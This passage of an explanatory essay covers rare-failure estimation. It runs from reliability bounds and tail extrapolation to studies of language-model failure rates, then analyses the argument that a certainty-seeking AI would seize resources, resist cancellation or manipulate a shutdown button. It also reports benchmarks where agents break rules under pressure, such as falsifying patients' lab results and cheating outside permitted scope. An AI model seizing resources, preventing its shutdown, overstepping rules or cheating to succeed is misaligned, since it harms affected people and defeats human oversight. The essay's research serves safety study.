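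### What clean tests can show

A real trial includes whatever the model left out, so testing avoids some of these problems. If a system fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. For the aviation limit of one failure per billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying.

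The test is also very hard to pass. A system that fails at the target rate of one in a million trials has only a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so a bound from three million starts in warm weather doesn't apply to starts in frost. It also assumes that the designer didn't use the same trials to choose the system. If 100 versions all have a failure probability of 3/n, about five of them will complete n trials without a failure. If the designer keeps one of those five and quotes the bound as if no other version had been tested, this is the optimizer's curse again.

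### Extending a tail beyond the data

When running three million trials is impractical, people often fit a curve to the most extreme values they have observed and extend it. Van Dantzig's straight line for high tides at Hook of Holland was one such extrapolation. Extreme-value theory gives a justification for this method, because under fairly general conditions the tails of very different distributions approach one of three standard shapes.

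The result holds only in the limit, however, and the data may not reach far enough into the tail to show which shape applies. Suppose the town knows that demand exceeds 146.5 in 1% of winters and 161.8 in 0.1% of winters. Three kinds of tail fit both figures exactly:

| Assumed tail of demand above its average | Probability that a tank of 195.1 runs short |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in a million |
| Exponential | 1 in 150,000 |
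| Power law | 1 in 33,000 |

The three tails match over the range the town has observed, but the risk is 30 times higher under one than under another. Extrapolation also assumes that the future resembles the past and that the same causes produce both moderate and extreme events. A long record of ordinary winters can't show how much oil people would use if the gas supply failed too.

### Rare failures of language models

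Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce thousands of safe answers and one dangerous one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular token on random inputs. They used three tiny models that always chose the most likely token, and ran each one on about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and check the estimates. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of the tokens in question.

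The most accurate estimators used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token likely and then reweighting the results. Another estimator recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes before its output. It split each set of activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This was less accurate but didn't require finding an input that causes the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* favours methods that don't need such an input, because a search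 may miss some catastrophic behaviour.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the search-based estimators often give zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. They also point out that Wu and Hilton calibrated the estimators using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

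Extrapolation is the basis of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The method predicts how dangerous the worst of many queries will be from a much smaller set:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model gives the harmful output.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
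4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60.

The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were underestimates. The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it if the test set misses a rare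 kind of query that often causes failures.

Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling leads to a bad answer. They make failures common in an altered copy of the model and then work back to the original:

- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a fixed vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers likelier, and then reweight the answers.
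- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. They don't need any examples of the failure to start with.
- Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change and push further in the same direction until failures are common. They then reweight those failures or extend the trend in the logarithm of the failure rate back to the safer model.

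All three methods need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's answers, so they could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 for extremely long outputs. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn that their results do not estimate how often such outputs occur in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method closer to real use, in which a new model continues conversations people had with an earlier one. AlgeriaTech reports this method's accuracy.

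| Source | Systems | Rarest failures covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Models with 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion | Typical error on the largest model a factor of 5 for the best method, 14 for a constant guess |
| Angell and colleagues | Five small open models | About 1 in 10,000 | Close to direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma-2 | 1 in a billion | On GPT-2, 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
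| Reichherzer and colleagues | Fine-tuned open models such as Qwen3-8B | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 |
| AlgeriaTech, on OpenAI's simulation | OpenAI's own models | 1 in 200,000 messages | Median error a factor of 1.5, worst errors about 10 |

These methods are a big improvement on counting failures. Reichherzer and colleagues needed about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate rates that would take hundreds of thousands to measure by counting. But the estimates of one-in-a-billion events that have been checked come from models far smaller than commercial chatbots, and even those estimates are often off by a factor of ten.

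The result also depends heavily on the exact prompt. For one harmful question, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. A harmless-looking rewording raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate figure for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for predicting how often the model will answer harmfully when millions of people ask the same thing in their own words.

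The judge that decides which answers count as failures, usually a second language model, is another source of error. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured failure rate can't fall much below 1 in 10,000, however safe the model is. If it overlooks some kind of harmful answer, the measured rate can be zero even though the model still gives answers of that kind.

Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. This could make the model safer, but because training searches through an enormous number of possible models, it can find one whose estimate is too low, just as the designer did with 100 designs.

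### Targets beyond the model's accuracy

A target far stricter than the model's accuracy gives a planner a reason to prefer designs with unknown risks. Suppose the town must choose between a steel tank and a new plastic one, and the probability of failure must be below 1 in a million. Steel tanks have been used for a century, and their known ways of failing have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. The plastic tank has a calculated failure probability of 1 in a billion, mainly because nobody has seen one fail, so only the plastic tank meets the target. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model is wrong, and a 10% chance of failure in that case, the plastic tank is about ten times as likely to fail as the steel one.

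Such a target also discourages investigation, much as the constraint in Blau's example gave the planner a reason to avoid information. When an engineer discovers a new way for the plastic tank to crack, its calculated risk rises, even though the tank is no more dangerous than before.

Targets that nobody can verify can still be worth setting. An aircraft system with a limit of one failure per billion flight hours can't depend on a single part that fails once in 100,000 hours, so its designers have to add a backup. Even if shared causes make both parts fail together once in a million hours, the system is ten times safer than with one part.

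Strict targets for parts can also come from splitting a modest target for the whole, as with the steps of a mission. If a machine with 1,000 parts may fail once in 100,000 uses, splitting that target equally allows each part one failure in 100 million uses. Testing every part to that standard would be impractical, but 300,000 trials of the whole machine without a failure would be enough to check the overall target.

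These benefits come from the backups and margins that designers add, but a cost-minimizing optimizer adds only what the calculation requires. In the pump example, if the model left out power cuts, a generator would add cost without improving the calculated reliability, so the optimizer would omit it. A separate rule requiring the pumps to have their own power supply would keep the generator in the design, whatever the calculated probability.

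## The argument that a certainty-seeking AI would use unlimited resources

A cost-minimizing optimizer stops adding pumps once the calculated reliability reaches the target, but a probability maximizer has no target. If pumps are free, it keeps adding them as long as each one raises the calculated chance of success at all. Some writers on AI safety argue that a very capable AI with this kind of objective would continue until it had used every resource within reach, even for a task as small as filling a cauldron.

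### Paperclips, a cauldron and a pink car

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI asked for just a million paperclips might use as many resources as one designed to make as many as possible, which would have a use for the whole planet. John Danaher's commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes his reasoning. A sensible AI can't be certain that it has made the million, so it never puts the probability of failure at exactly zero. It keeps making paperclips to lower that probability, and it may build a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have failed. If the order is for exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so the AI counts and recounts them instead. One name for this endless checking is over-verification. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the same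 argument for an order of ten.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then can't make it stop. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, he gives a robot this objective:

utility = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

He sees two problems with this objective. It leaves out everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods. It also sets no limit on effort, because the robot can always make a full cauldron slightly more likely, for example by pouring in more water or by building other robots in case something happens to it.

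The second problem, as Nate Soares puts it in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, is that a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, makes the same comparison for an AI that has to paint one car pink. It also argues more generally that the AI will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every result it could aim for, there is a better one that takes one more erg (a tiny amount of energy).

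The conclusion does follow from that condition. It is much less clear that the condition holds for a real task. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI values only the success of its task.
2. Resources cost it nothing.
3. Whatever it has already done, some further action would raise the probability of success.
4. Drastic action, such as seizing resources from people, does not itself endanger the task.
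5. The AI can tell very small differences in probability apart.

### Other goals and small costs

An AI that values only success is a P-model planner. In operations research, a P-model usually includes a budget, such as the town's budget of 130 for its tank. The AI in the argument has no budget, so it is limited only by the resources it can obtain.

Even a tiny penalty for using resources would keep the AI from using them without limit. Suppose the AI has made its million paperclips, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pile is short. Each recount has a 90% chance of finding any remaining shortfall, which the AI then makes up. The first recount lowers the probability of failure by 9 in 10,000, the second by 9 in 100,000, and so on. If the penalty for each recount is a millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after three. If it is a billionth, the AI stops after six, and it recounts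 forever only if the penalty is zero.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, published online with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would want all the resources there are if it had even one goal it was never certain of having achieved. People stop checking that they locked the front door partly because they have other things to do, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having other goals would not stop an AI in the same way.

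They are right that having other goals isn't enough. An AI that wants electricity for other projects will use less of it to count paperclips, but it won't want less electricity overall. In the recounting example, the AI does want to use less overall, because it treats using resources as a loss in itself. A preference for leaving resources to the people who already have them would have the same effect. But the uncertain goal they describe leads the AI to seize resources only if the other premises also hold for that goal.

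### What another check is worth

In the talk, Yudkowsky says the robot keeps going because a probability never reaches 1. But even when a probability is below 1, there may be no way to raise it. The roulette player with 500 has a 47.4% chance of reaching 1,000, and no strategy improves on that.

For a check on finished work, the change in the probability of success is

gain = f × d × r − (1 − f) × h

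Here f is the probability that the task has failed, d is the probability that the check detects the failure, r is the probability that the AI can then repair it, and h is the probability that the check ruins a task that had succeeded.

Successful recounts reduce f but not h. Suppose each recount has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire that destroys the paperclips and the factory. The AI then stops after three recounts, even if they use no resources, because a fourth would be more likely to start a fire than to find a shortfall.

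The remaining errors also get harder to detect, because the early recounts find the easy ones. If the AI's cameras are faulty in a way that affects every count, the hundredth count will miss the same shortfall as the first, just as extra pumps don't help in a power cut. Bostrom's AI might then build its huge computer, which could help if the fault is in the cameras. But if the fault is in the AI's own reasoning, the AI may well build it into the new computer too.

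Finally, r is zero once a failure can no longer be repaired. Checking therefore helps only to the extent that a failure is likely, detectable and still repairable.

An AI could also keep checking forever without using every available resource. A nightly recount takes the same small amount of electricity each time, and an AI without a deadline has no reason to do all the recounts at once. The world's energy supply would limit the number of recounts only if the AI planned over an extremely long time.

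### How finely an AI can compare plans

The AI would need roughly 760 million trials of each plan to detect by experiment that one fails once in a million attempts and the other fails 10% less often. For plans it can't test, it has to rely on a model, and the model's errors are likely to be far larger than that difference.

The AI doesn't always need to estimate the probabilities, however. If two plans are identical except that one has an extra lock on the warehouse, the AI can tell that the one with the lock is safer without knowing how likely a burglary is. So this premise is plausible for small additions to a plan, but much less plausible when the AI has to compare completely different plans, such as recounting the paperclips and taking over the power grid.

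Computer arithmetic also limits some comparisons. Many programs store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so they round a success probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1. A program that stores the probability of failure instead can still represent 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁸ as different numbers. Rounding would not make the AI safe, because it produces ties, and an AI that picks at random among tied plans may pick one that floods the workshop.

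### When a seizure is riskier than the task

Suppose an ordinary plan with a second check fails once in 100,000 times. The AI could instead seize factories, power stations and computers, but there is a 1% chance that people would stop it and the task would fail. Even if the task were certain to succeed after a successful seizure, this plan would fail 1,000 times as often as the ordinary one. A probability maximizer would therefore choose the ordinary plan, even if it did not care about the people it would have robbed.

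In general, let f be the failure probability of the best ordinary plan, s the chance that people stop the seizure and so ruin the task, and g the chance that the task fails even after a successful seizure. The maximizer prefers the seizure only if

s + (1 − s) × g < f

The more reliable an AI's ordinary plan is, the more reliable a seizure of resources has to be to improve its chance of success. If the AI is already 99.999% sure of success, a seizure can add at most 0.001 percentage points to that probability, while a failed attempt could remove almost all of it.

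Many ways of getting more resources carry far less risk. An AI with $10,000 in its account and a job that needs $50 could spend the other $9,950 on spare parts and extra inspections without anyone trying to stop it. Arbital's condition is quite plausible for such spending, so the argument gives much stronger support to the conclusion that the AI would use up whatever resources people let it use than to the conclusion that it would take more by force.

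Greater capability can remove the protection. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also published with their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that smarter agents with more resources get more done for the same effort. A superintelligent AI might find a seizure easy, but it would also be better at making paperclips without one. Whether a seizure improves its odds therefore depends on which falls faster, the risk that the seizure fails or the risk of failing to make the paperclips without it. The table sets g = 0, meaning that the AI is certain to reach its goal after a successful seizure, which favours the argument.

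| Situation | Best ordinary plan fails | People stop the seizure | Maximizer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Second check |
| AI ten times better at both | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Second check |
| Ordinary plan can't improve further, seizure gets much easier | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | Seizure |
| Starting point, but the owner may cancel the job | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | Seizure |

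In the third row, ordinary plans have a minimum failure probability set by something outside the AI's control, such as an earthquake. Plans to seize power also have a minimum, set by the chance that the AI has misjudged how people would react. Taking over the world is a complicated plan that nobody has tested, so the AI's model of it is probably less reliable than its model of a paperclip factory.

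However, the AI has to recognize this. If it ignores its own possible errors, it may estimate the risk of a seizure at 1 in 10 million and attempt it when the real risk is much higher. The optimizer's curse makes this mistake more likely. The attempt would go against the AI's own objective, but it could still harm the people in its way.

The case in the last row requires no increase in capability. The 1 in 100,000 chance of failure covers only the AI's own mistakes. If there is also a 2% chance that the owner cancels the job, and the objective counts an unfinished job as a failure, the ordinary plan fails about one time in 50. Preventing the cancellation then becomes the best way to improve the odds of success.

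Yudkowsky considers changing the objective so that the robot also gets the maximum score for suspending itself when someone presses a button. Suspending itself is probably easier than keeping a cauldron full, so the robot would have a reason to get someone to press the button, or to press it itself.

### Whether a limited goal is still safer

Ordering a million paperclips from an AI may not guarantee safety, but it is much safer than ordering as many as possible. Suppose the AI can make a million by ordinary means or try to seize enough resources to make a trillion, and a failed attempt leaves it with none. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it attempts the seizure when the chance of success is above one in a million. If its goal is to make only a million and its ordinary plan fails once in 100,000 times, it attempts the seizure only when the chance of success is above 99.999%. Between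 those two thresholds, only the AI with the unlimited goal attempts the seizure.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that an AI's unintended preferences are not intrinsically dangerous if they take few resources to satisfy. A good person can be hungry, for example, but almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. The danger is that developers may leave an AI in a similar position, where getting around their control is the best way to get what it wants. In the inequality, this would mean they had let f become large.

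Yudkowsky and Soares give two main answers. A limited goal may still be enormous, and an AI that would be satisfied with a single solar system would probably start with this one. The AI may also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival.

The first answer is a good reason not to rely on an AI's goal being limited when nobody knows the limit, but it doesn't apply to a goal of making a million paperclips, where the limit is known. The second answer depends on how long the goal lasts, since a rival that might appear in ten years doesn't threaten a delivery due this afternoon.

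### What follows from arbitrary goals

The claim about certainty is part of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, including resources and their own survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that this thesis confuses what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to become billionaires because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

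Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were random. Each possible world gets a desirability score, drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score. For an act A that leads to world W with probability P(W), the expected score varies from one draw of desires to another with a standard deviation proportional to

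√(sum of P(W)² over all worlds)

The spread of an act's score is 1 if the act has a certain outcome and one half if it has four equally likely outcomes. An act with a larger spread is more likely to have the highest score, and also more likely to have the lowest. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain outcome and two acts with four equally likely outcomes, she picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time.

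So random desires produce a preference for leaving less to chance, but the preference is mild in this example. It also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people. Gallow points out that the result of such a plan would depend on how people responded, so the plan could leave more to chance than the alternatives.

Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices open later. Gallow concludes that the three biases together give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

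These results apply less well to the robot with the cauldron. Its desires are far from random, since it gives the same score to every world with a full cauldron and the same lower score to all others. Such an agent always prefers a plan that is certain to fill the cauldron over any uncertain plan.

Gallow thinks it is more realistic to allow that an agent may also care about how it achieves its goal. For example, an AI that enjoys calculating the digits of π might not want to stop in order to conquer the world. Whether a given AI has such desires depends on how its developers trained it, and Gallow calls for more empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

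### Which tasks the argument reaches

Gallow gives another example, in which Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no reason to collect resources first, because that would keep you waiting. But the goal has no end date, so once you have the milk, she can start making sure that she really delivered it. Nothing she does then can undo the delivery, and if people stop her, she loses only the chance to fix a failure that almost certainly didn't occur.

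The premise that drastic action doesn't endanger the task is therefore much easier to satisfy once the task is finished. Sia would still start with quiet checks, since a failed attempt to seize resources would end those too. She would have a reason to try something drastic only when the checks had nothing left to find. By then the possible gain in certainty might be one in a trillion, and almost any drawback or competing preference would outweigh it. For small, finished tasks, the argument works only if the AI cares about nothing else at all.

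An order to deliver a quart of milk within ten minutes removes even that reason, because nobody can fix a failed delivery after the ten minutes are up. *Superintelligence 12* likewise suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make building infrastructure less worthwhile.

One could reply, in Bostrom's style, that the AI can't be certain the deadline has passed, because its clock may be wrong. Quietly checking again would still be the better choice, because if time remains, seizing resources could ruin the delivery.

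The deadline has to be part of the objective, though. If it is only a note in the instructions, milk that arrives late still counts as a success. Soares defines a "Task" as a goal that is bounded in time and also in space, in how far the AI can fulfil it and in the effort it takes, and he wants every optimizing process inside the AI to be bounded in the same ways.

Tasks that require the AI to protect something are different. Suppose a car has to stay pink, and with ordinary precautions there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody repaints it. The total risk over 100 years is about 1%. If the car has to stay pink for longer than that, a seizure that people would stop 1% of the time becomes the better option, provided it eliminates the yearly risk. The AI has much more to gain here than Sia does after a delivery, so a tiny penalty wouldn't deter it.

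Whether a goal that repeats every year is safer depends on how the objective adds up the years. It might be safer because a failed seizure would end all the AI's future production. Suppose the AI has to make a million paperclips every year for 1,000 years, and the ordinary plan fails in one year out of 10,000.

| Objective | Ordinary plan | Seizure that people stop 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that every year succeeds | 90.5% | 99% |
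| Expected number of successful years | 999.9 | 990 |

An AI whose goal is an unbroken record of success prefers the seizure, while one that aims for as many successful years as possible prefers the ordinary plan, however many years there are, because it can fail one year and carry on with the next. A joint requirement to succeed in every year of a long period can therefore make drastic action attractive even to an AI that is very reliable in any single year.

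The argument is also stronger for difficult tasks, with or without a deadline. Suppose the best ordinary plan for curing a disease would fail 40% of the time, and a plan that involves seizing laboratories and computers would fail 1% of the time. The seizure raises the probability of success by 39 percentage points, so the AI would choose it unless its other preferences counted the seizure as a loss worth more than 39% of the value of the cure. Most tasks that people would want a superintelligent AI for are probably more like curing a disease than painting a car.

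## How reliable current AI agents are and what they do under pressure to succeed

Present AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software, are far from reliable enough for one more nine to be the main improvement left. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which it estimates the agent succeeds 50% of the time. To find this length, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours. An agent at that level can complete tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, but half of its attempts at tasks that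 long fail.

### Task lengths at 99% and 99.9%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from 50% to higher reliabilities. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains. If T is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

P = 0.5^(t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Solving for t gives the longest task the agent can do at a required reliability:

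t = T × ln(P) / ln(0.5)

An agent with a 27-hour half-life, meaning it completes 27-hour tasks half the time, can complete 23-minute tasks with 99% reliability and 2.3-minute tasks with 99.9% reliability. Each additional nine of reliability divides the task length by ten. Ord suggests that success falls with task length because a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can make the whole task fail, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

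METR also publishes time horizons at 80% success, and they have been shorter than a constant failure rate would imply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies 19 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 15. The gap was wider for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that relays METR's results, gives GPT-5's horizons as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while a constant failure rate would imply 44 minutes at 80%.

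In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. It has one extra parameter, k:

P = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which makes success less likely than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than T and more likely on longer ones. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon.

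| Required reliability | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and they depend on the choice of curve as heavily as the town's tail estimates did. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". All of these smooth curves may be unsuitable for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. An agent should then fail about as often on a 2.3-minute task as on a 23-minute one, whereas the constant-rate model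 predicts a tenfold difference.

The 27 hours are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Benchmark tasks may also be easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

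Even on the most favourable of these figures, agents are several nines short of the reliability targets in aviation or mobile networks. Under the constant-rate model, an agent would need a half-life of about 6,900 hours, roughly 260 times the present best, to be 99.99% reliable on a one-hour task.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord reads a k below 1 as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same curve. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The agent seems less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, although its hourly failure rate on each task is constant.

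Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an analysis Zhao cites, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is on average about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, even with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so this result suggests that the rate rises.

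That inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao tested a version of this assumption. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiment used small models and arithmetic, so it may not carry over to software work, and nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

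When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell to about the level of the short chain. Cutting a long job into pieces and checking each result may therefore improve reliability more than the half-life model implies. In that model, splitting a task helps only because a failed piece can be repeated.

Running the whole task again helps less, because repeated attempts share causes of failure. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent.

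### Agents that cannot succeed within the rules

The argument about a certainty-seeking AI is about what an agent does to raise its chance of success. Two benchmarks test agents in situations where they can't reach the goal without breaking a rule, and vary how strongly the instructions emphasize success.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 jobs, each with a performance target. Each job has two versions that differ only in the user's prompt. One orders the agent to achieve the result, while the other only makes clear that a good result would be valuable. In one job, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 as having "data entry errors" and overwrote their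 laboratory results.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models as agents in seven fictional organizations, on 97 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and the person who could sign is away. In one version the rule is in an internal document, and in another the user states it. The researchers ran each task with and without pressure to persist. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to complete the work, a sentence from the user telling the agent not to stop until everything was done, and up to six automatic reminders to keep going.

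| Benchmark | Models | Violations, weaker pressure | Violations, stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average of 12 | 29.2% | 33.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document | Average of 12 | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document | gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% |
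| Lee and colleagues, rule stated by the user | Average of 12 | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In the first benchmark, ordering models to achieve the result made violations more common in eight models and less common in three. Each model did only about 40 runs per version, so GPT-5.5's drop amounts to three runs, and the small average difference is weak evidence. Both versions apply some pressure, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the models would cheat without any. Claude Opus 4.7's lack of violations is also weak evidence of reliability, because with 40 scenarios the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 8.8%.

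The second benchmark gives much better evidence that pressure matters, because violations rose under pressure in 21 of 24 combinations of model and rule position. But the position of the rule mattered more than the pressure. Agents under pressure that got the rule from the user broke it far less often than agents under no pressure that read it in a document.

In both benchmarks, an agent that follows the rule cannot reach the goal, so breaking the rule raises its chance of success from zero to nearly one. In the theoretical argument, the agent with the cauldron takes drastic steps just to raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. An agent with only a mild interest in finishing its work could therefore fail these benchmarks and still not care about so small an increase.

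The results are evidence that current agents are not pure probability maximizers, which would break the rule whenever they could. Under pressure, Lee and colleagues' agents still left the document's rule unbroken in 56% of runs, and GLM 5.3 did so in 99%. Some agents may have been unable to find the forbidden route, especially gpt-oss-20b, which often used no work tools. But many stopped because of the rule and reported that the work was unfinished.

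Agents also break rules without being urged to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, counting any action outside the permitted scope as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, though none had been prompted to, and that when asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

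### Completion training, misreading and a taste for certainty

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions too broadly, and suggested over-persistence as a possible reason. Such behaviour could have at least three causes.

Training may reward completed tasks more than honest reports of failure. An agent trained this way would tend to cheat when it was stuck and stop once its work passed inspection, and the training would give it no particular reason to make a good result more certain. Lee and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI that fits this pattern, in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. Lee and colleagues' own benchmark adds persistence through prompts, so it doesn't test the effect of training. A direct test would train two copies of a model and give only one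 of them credit for stopping honestly.

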